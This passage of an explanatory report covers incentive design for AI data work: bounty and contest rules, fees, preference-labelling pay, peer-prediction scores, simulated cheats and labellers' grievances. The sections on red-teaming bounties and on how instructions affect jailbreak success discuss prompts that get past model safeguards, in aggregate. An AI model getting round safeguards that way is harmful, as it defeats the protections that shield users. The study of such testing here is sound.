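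Public programmes also attract many worthless reports. Wang and colleagues note that reports written with AI greatly increased reviewers' work in 2025. If a review costs $100 and only one report in 50 is valid, the sponsor spends $5,000 on reviews for each valid finding before paying any bounty. GitHub split its programme into public and private parts after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

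### Contests with free identities

False accounts and copies can distort contests just as they distort data valuation. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study contests in which anyone can try to improve a public best score, opening another account costs nothing, and the organisers publish every improvement for others to build on. In a version of their example, Ben raises the score from 0 to 4, then Ana raises it to 14 in two steps of 5:

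| Rule | Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to whoever holds the best score | Someone copies Ana's entry and adds 0.01 | Ana loses $1,000 |
| $600 and $400 for the two largest total gains | Ana enters her two steps under two names | Ana gains $400 and Ben loses $400 |
| $100 per point plus $50 per accepted step | Ana cuts one step into ten | Ana gains nine extra bonuses, or $450 |
| $100 per point | Any of these | Ana and Ben earn the same as before, and the copier earns $1 |

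The last rule works because the pay for the pieces adds up to the pay for the whole. More generally, the sponsor can choose any price curve Φ in advance, as long as it never falls, and pay Φ(z) − Φ(y) for raising the score from y to z. If Ana cuts that step into n pieces, with scores running from y₀ = y to yₙ = z, she earns

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[\Phi(y_k)-\Phi(y_{k-1})\bigr]=\Phi(z)-\Phi(y)$$

Zanolini and Le prove that no other rules based only on a step's starting and final scores prevent contributors from gaining by splitting or merging steps. If the sponsor paid the square of each gain, for example, one step of 10 would earn 100 but ten steps of 1 would earn only 10 in total, so contributors would save up small improvements and submit them together.

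They also recalculated the payments for a real contest with $20,000 in prizes, using 44 improvements by 27 contestants. Under the published rules, one contestant could have gained as much as $4,167 by using extra identities. If pay had been proportional to improvement, the gain would have been zero. The calculation assumes the same work under both sets of rules, and it doesn't show whether anyone cheated or how people would have behaved under different rules.

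The result depends on exact scores, but the sponsor can only estimate an attack's success rate. If an attack works 40% of the time and the sponsor tests each submission 20 times, a contributor who submits it ten times will get a best score of about 57% on average. Testing accepted entries again before paying reduces this advantage. But Zanolini and Le prove that, with the kind of noise they consider, any rule that never takes money back must either pay for some useless entries or pay nobody.

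One proposed remedy is to charge a fee for each entry equal to what a useless one would earn on average. In a simulation of a contest to improve a language model, a useless entry had a 16% chance of being accepted and earned about $389 if it was, so the fee was about $62. The fee cut the average profit from submitting 100 useless entries from $6,172 to roughly zero. Honest contributors paid about $124 in fees out of $1,005 in earnings. The fee fails if contributors can make their results noisier than the sponsor expected. In red-teaming, it would deter people who submit worthless AI-written reports in bulk, but it would also discourage beginners and volunteers.

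If Ben's finding helped Ana make hers, a sponsor may want to pay him too. The sponsor could ask Ana whose work she used, but she could falsely name a second account of her own. If the sponsor can't tell whether the credit is honest, a rule that neither rewards false credit nor penalises honest credit can pay no more for credit than it costs to lie.

### When a finding has a measurable scale

Paying in proportion to improvement requires a score that rises as findings get better, such as the number of questions cleared in a fixed test set. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that cleared all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several prompts. A sponsor could instead pay for every improvement on the best score so far. If the total paid for reaching a score of n were Φ(n) = $250 × n², clearing the first question would earn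 $250, going from nine to ten would earn $4,750, and the total for all ten would still be $25,000. Contributors would then have less reason to hold back partial successes.

The sponsor would still have to decide what to count. Suppose Ben's prompt clears the first four questions and Ana's clears the next four. If the score is the most questions any one prompt has cleared, Ana earns nothing. If it is the total number of questions cleared by at least one prompt, Ben earns $4,000 and Ana earns $12,000 for the same number of questions, because the price rises for later ones. Under this second score, a flat $2,500 per question would pay them equally, but neither pricing method gives contributors an extra reason to find one prompt that clears every question. In a confidential programme, contributors would also have to trust the sponsor's record of the best score.

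Many findings can't be compared on a common scale. For example, no test score shows whether leaking medical records is a worse failure than making an unauthorised purchase. The sponsor can set a fixed bounty for each level of severity, but contributors can then earn more by splitting one weakness into several reports. Google's reviewers merge reports that come from the same underlying software problem. Merging takes more judgement when ten prompts get past a model's safeguards, because they may not have a single identifiable cause. The sponsor could retrain the model against the first reported prompt and pay for the others only if they still work, but this is slow, and retraining may block unrelated attacks by chance.

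### How instructions affect the findings

Contributors also look where the instructions tell them to look. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions. A language model followed each version to attack five models, including a copy of itself, and a different model judged 20,812 of the results.

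| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad type of harm / narrower type / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The type of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the model under attack. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because the researchers didn't add or remove them separately. Each of the five original sets either had them or didn't, so other differences between the sets could explain the results. The study also didn't test people, who might respond differently, especially when money is at stake.

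A higher success rate isn't always better for the sponsor. Showing contributors example attacks may lead them to imitate what the sponsor already knows, and paying per success would strengthen that tendency. Feffer and colleagues argue that when an exercise finds few harms of some kind, the cause may be the instructions as much as the model. If nobody has searched an area, there are no successes there to pay for, but the sponsor can assign some contributors to it and pay them by the hour.

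## Putting a scheme together and testing it

A sponsor can start by considering who the contributors are and what they supply. For each common case, the table lists a suggested first choice, a backup, and the failure to watch for. Nobody seems to have compared all these methods on the same contributors, so the choices are based on judgement rather than test results.

| Contributors and data | First choice | Backup | Failure to watch for |
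|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers, pairs with fairly clear answers | Known-answer questions, with pay for each right answer | Repeated items | Workers recognise the checks |
| Paid workers, matters of taste | Flat pay, with repeated items to prompt a review | Bonus-penalty rule | The backup penalises honest minorities |
| Paid workers, safety labels | Occasional checks by a trusted expert | Correlated agreement | Everyone labels by topic or length |
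| Unpaid chatbot users, preferences | Comparing two models of known unequal quality | A limit on votes per account | Users with unusual tastes look inattentive |
| People with a stake in the result, preferences | Medians or randomly chosen contributors | Charges for influence, if they are organisations | False identities |
| Data sellers, whole datasets | Shapley values for single items, after removing copies | A fixed price | Paraphrased copies |
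| Organisations pooling data | One-for-one swaps | Accuracy shaping | Members pad their share with guesses |
| Red-teamers, attacks | Bounties, plus hourly pay for neglected areas | Pay for progress on a fixed test | One weakness split into several reports |

False identities can affect paid work too. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. If a rule compares contributors' answers, a buyer with several accounts could submit matching answers from them.

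### A scheme for 10,000 preference pairs

Suppose a sponsor wants labels for 10,000 preference pairs from 100 paid contributors, at $1 a label. Careful people agree on most of the pairs. One label per pair would cost $10,000, but the sponsor would have little evidence of who had read the responses. It therefore adds 20 known-answer questions for each contributor and gets a second label on one pair in five:

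| Part of the batch | Labels per contributor | Total cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with one label | 80 | $8,000 | Training |
| Pairs with two labels | 40 | $4,000 | Training, and deciding whom to review |
| Known-answer questions | 20 | $2,000 | Pay |

The labelling bill rises to $14,000. Half of the extra $4,000 buys second opinions that the sponsor can also train on.

The known-answer questions also cost money to prepare. If an expert charges $5 to confirm each one, a pool of 400 costs $2,000. Each question would then appear in five batches on average, while ordinary pairs appear in at most two, so a large group that compared batches could find the checks. A pool of 1,000 would cost $5,000, but the sponsor could then use each question exactly twice, like a pair with two labels, which would hide the checks much better.

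Each contributor gets $45 for the batch plus $5 for every known-answer question they get right. Suppose careful contributors get 95% of these right and value the effort of examining each pair at 25 cents, or $35 for the batch. A careful contributor then earns $140 on average, or $105 after subtracting the value of that effort, while a guesser averages $95. Luck changes a careful contributor's pay only a little, with a standard deviation of about $5.

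Agreement on the 40 shared pairs doesn't affect pay, because paying for it would penalise contributors who honestly disagree with the majority. A person reviews a contributor's work if the contributor matches their peers on 22 or fewer of the shared pairs, or gets 14 or fewer of the known-answer questions right.

The sponsor tells contributors the pay formula, that 20 of the 140 pairs have known answers, and that disagreeing with other people never lowers pay. It also tells them what triggers a review, whether they may use a language model, and how to appeal. It keeps secret only which 20 pairs have known answers. Contributors might still conform to avoid a review, so they shouldn't lose pay or work because of one unless it finds a real problem.

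### Simulating cheats before launch

The sponsor can test these rules on simulated contributors before paying anyone. Suppose one response in each pair is better, and honest contributors choose it 80% of the time. Other contributors paste a language model's usual answer, which, as in the earlier example, is right on 70% of ordinary pairs but matches the accuracy of careful people on the known-answer questions. Colluders recognise the known-answer questions and choose the longer response on all other pairs, where it is the better one half the time.

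| Simulated contributor | Average pay | Average matches on 40 shared pairs | Chance that low agreement triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $140 | 27.2 | 6% |
| Guesses on everything | $95 | 20.0 | 79% |
| Recognises the checks and guesses on the rest | $140 | 20.0 | 79% |
| Pastes a language model's answers | $140 | 24.3 | 28% |
| One of 10 colluders | $140 | 21.8 | 59% |
| One of 50 colluders | $140 | 29.9 | Under 1% |

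The first four rows assume everyone else is honest. The known-answer questions catch about 98% of people who guess on everything, so the second labels are mainly useful against people who can recognise those questions.

The scheme has two clear weaknesses. A contributor who pastes in a model's answers gets full pay and usually escapes review, so the sponsor should also calculate the conditioned score, which discounts agreement that the model's answer explains. If half of the contributors collude, low agreement triggers a review for 37% of the honest ones and almost none of the colluders. A sponsor that suspects widespread collusion should have an expert check a random sample of everyone's labels.

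A simulation covers only the cheats the sponsor thought of, and it relies on assumptions about how people will behave. A small paid pilot can show how long the work takes and whether contributors understand how they are paid. If careful contributors get only 85% of the known-answer questions right, some of the "known" answers are probably debatable.

### Whether scores rank honest people correctly

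A score can detect guessing and still poorly measure which honest contributors do better work. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, say that a payment rule has measurement integrity if its rewards reliably measure the quality of each person's reports. Guarantees about average pay don't ensure this. For example, a student who deserves a B has reason to complain about a lottery between an A and an F, even if the average grade would be a B.

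They tested this on students who grade each other's work. In their simulation, each of 500 students handed in assignments and graded four classmates per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in effort and generosity but reported honestly. For each course length from one to 15 assignments, they ran 50 simulated semesters and checked whether the students who graded most accurately earned the most. They repeated the test with real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

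A separate test measured the reward for misreporting. In a simulated class of 100, between 10 and 90 students used a dishonest strategy, such as moving every grade towards the typical grade. The researchers then switched one honest student to the same strategy and recorded how that student's rank changed.

| Payment rule | Ranking honest graders | Resisting misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average grade | Very good | Poor |
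| Plain agreement | Fairly good | Poor |
| Correlated agreement | Poor | Mixed |
| Peer truth serum | Poor | Good on the real grades |
| Logarithmic rule with a model of the graders | Fairly good | Very good |

The logarithmic rule compares how often two reports occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$R(a,b) = \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}, \qquad \text{score} = 1 + \ln R(\text{same item}) - R(\text{different items})$$

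In the earlier safety-label example, R is 1.48 when both contributors say "unsafe", 1.06 when both say "safe" and 0.83 when they disagree. The logarithms are 0.39, 0.06 and −0.18, so agreeing on the rare answer earns the most. For honest contributors, the last term averages 1, so it cancels the first term on average.

The rule did well only when Burrell and Schoenebeck calculated R from a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. Estimating R directly from the reports worked poorly, probably because there were so few of them. Even the longest simulated course produced only 60 grades per student. With the model, switching to a dishonest strategy almost never improved a simulated student's average rank.

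The results on the real grades were noisier but broadly similar. They may not carry over to preference pairs, which have two possible answers instead of eleven and often no true grade. For preference pairs, a sponsor could try adapting the method by estimating each contributor's reliability together with the Bradley-Terry scores.

The scheme for 10,000 pairs has the same shortage of data. Suppose one honest contributor chooses the better response 85% of the time and another 75%. The more accurate contributor gets the higher agreement score only about 72% of the time if each has 40 shared pairs. Raising that to 95% would take more than 300 pairs each. This is another reason to use agreement only to trigger reviews.

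### The INCLUDE-2.0 pay schedule

A sponsor can also look for weaknesses in a pay schedule by working out what a selfish contributor would do. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) gives the schedule for a dataset that tests what language models know about different regions, using more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages. People who supplied new questions could choose between money and co-authorship of the paper.

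For up to 2,000 questions, the payment is

$$P = N(r+b)m$$

where N is the number of questions, r is the rate per question and b is 5 cents if the source exam needs manual parsing. The multiplier m is 1.05 for one or two subject areas and 1.10 for three or more. The table shows the payments for one subject area with no parsing:

| Questions | Rate | Payment at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
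| 300–500 | $0.50 | $262.50 |
| 501–800 | $0.60 | $504 |
| 801–1,200 | $0.65 | $819 |
| 1,201–2,000 | $0.70 | $1,470 |
| Over 2,000 | $50 per extra 1,000 | No limit |

The schedule mainly rewards volume. Because the higher rate applies to every question, the 501st question raises the payment by about $53 and the 1,201st by about $64. Someone with 490 good questions has a strong reason to find 11 more, regardless of their quality.

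The payment formula also rewards contributors for combining or dividing their work. Two people who submit 500 questions each earn a total of $525, but would get $682.50 by submitting all 1,000 under one name. Someone with 4,000 questions earns $1,570 from one account and $2,940 from two. A flat rate per accepted question would remove both incentives. The diversity bonus is easy to exploit too. The formula sets no minimum number of questions per subject, so a single question from a third subject would raise the whole payment.

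The formula doesn't depend on whether the questions are correct. Romanou and colleagues check that separately by having native speakers compare each question and its answer options with the original exam, fix mistakes and remove items that depend on pictures or tables. These checks make the schedule less risky than it looks, but they work because the original documents exist. Preference labels have no such original, so if a sponsor paid for them this way, a contributor could earn the top rate by guessing 1,201 times. Co-authorship may give people more reason to care about quality, since their names are on the result.

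### What mistakes cost honest contributors

Every check flags some honest people. Suppose ten of the 100 contributors recognise the known-answer questions and guess on the rest. Low agreement would trigger reviews for about eight of them and for eight or nine of the 90 honest contributors. If the sponsor automatically rejected the work of everyone flagged, about half of the people who lost their pay would have done nothing wrong.

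Data workers describe losses like these in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the US technology workers' union AWU-CWA and its partner TechEquity. Of 160 workers surveyed, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may be overrepresented.

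One worker said people can't improve if they don't know why a platform rejected their work. Another lost access for three months, with no formal way to appeal, until a manager stepped in. Someone without business expertise marked down a business expert's answers. The expert said managers often told people to make up for a bad score by doing more tasks instead of handling the appeal.

Time limits can especially penalise careful people. More than half of the workers with target times thought these were often too short for accurate work. On one red-teaming project, contributors had two hours to make the AI fail and got nothing if it didn't. Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding* reports that the labelling company Handshake AI suspended contractors and withheld thousands of dollars, citing slow work as one reason. Contributors may be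 slow because they left the computer or because they read both responses.

Companies often dispute such reports. Kenyan labellers told AFP (2025) that the platform Remotasks cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed. Its parent company said it had closed accounts that broke its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Outsiders can rarely tell who is right, partly because confidentiality agreements often keep workers from reporting problems or seeking a remedy, as GIZ (2026) found in a study of data work in Asia and Africa.

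An appeals process would reduce the harm. In the scheme for 10,000 pairs, the sponsor could pay for finished work while a review is under way, show contributors the disputed labels, and have a new reviewer decide the appeal within a week. The reviewer should look for signs of carelessness on clear pairs, because an unusual preference isn't a mistake.

Platforms may withhold explanations to avoid helping cheats, but Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker, objects that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". If a contributor missed six known-answer questions, the sponsor could explain by showing them all six, then replace the questions for only $30.

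Some of these protections are becoming law in the EU. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers people who work through digital platforms, which should include at least some labelling platforms. It gives them rights to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions, and a way to contest decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but all except four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026).

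### What to document

Other people can't judge a dataset's incentives unless the sponsor records them. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 experiments in which paid online workers made decisions with AI help. Base pay appeared in 83 of the papers and bonuses in 52, but researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts. Only five papers discussed what participants knew about the scheme. In one of those experiments, the researchers promised a bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone.

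Kaur and colleagues recommend recording:

- the purpose of the incentives and the behaviour they should encourage
- the base pay and the reason for the amount
- the largest possible bonus, the measure of performance, and the formula that turns performance into pay
- the average and median amounts that people actually earned
- participants' views on whether the pay was fair and motivating
- any effects the scheme may have had on the results.

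For the scheme above, the record would list $45 in base pay, a bonus of up to $100, the $5 rate and the 25-cent estimate of effort they are based on. Since the review covers experiments and not training datasets, a sponsor should also report the number of reviews, rejections, appeals and reversals, and which labels it removed. If appeals overturn half of the rejections, the threshold is probably too strict, and the dataset may be missing the views of honest people who disagreed with the majority.
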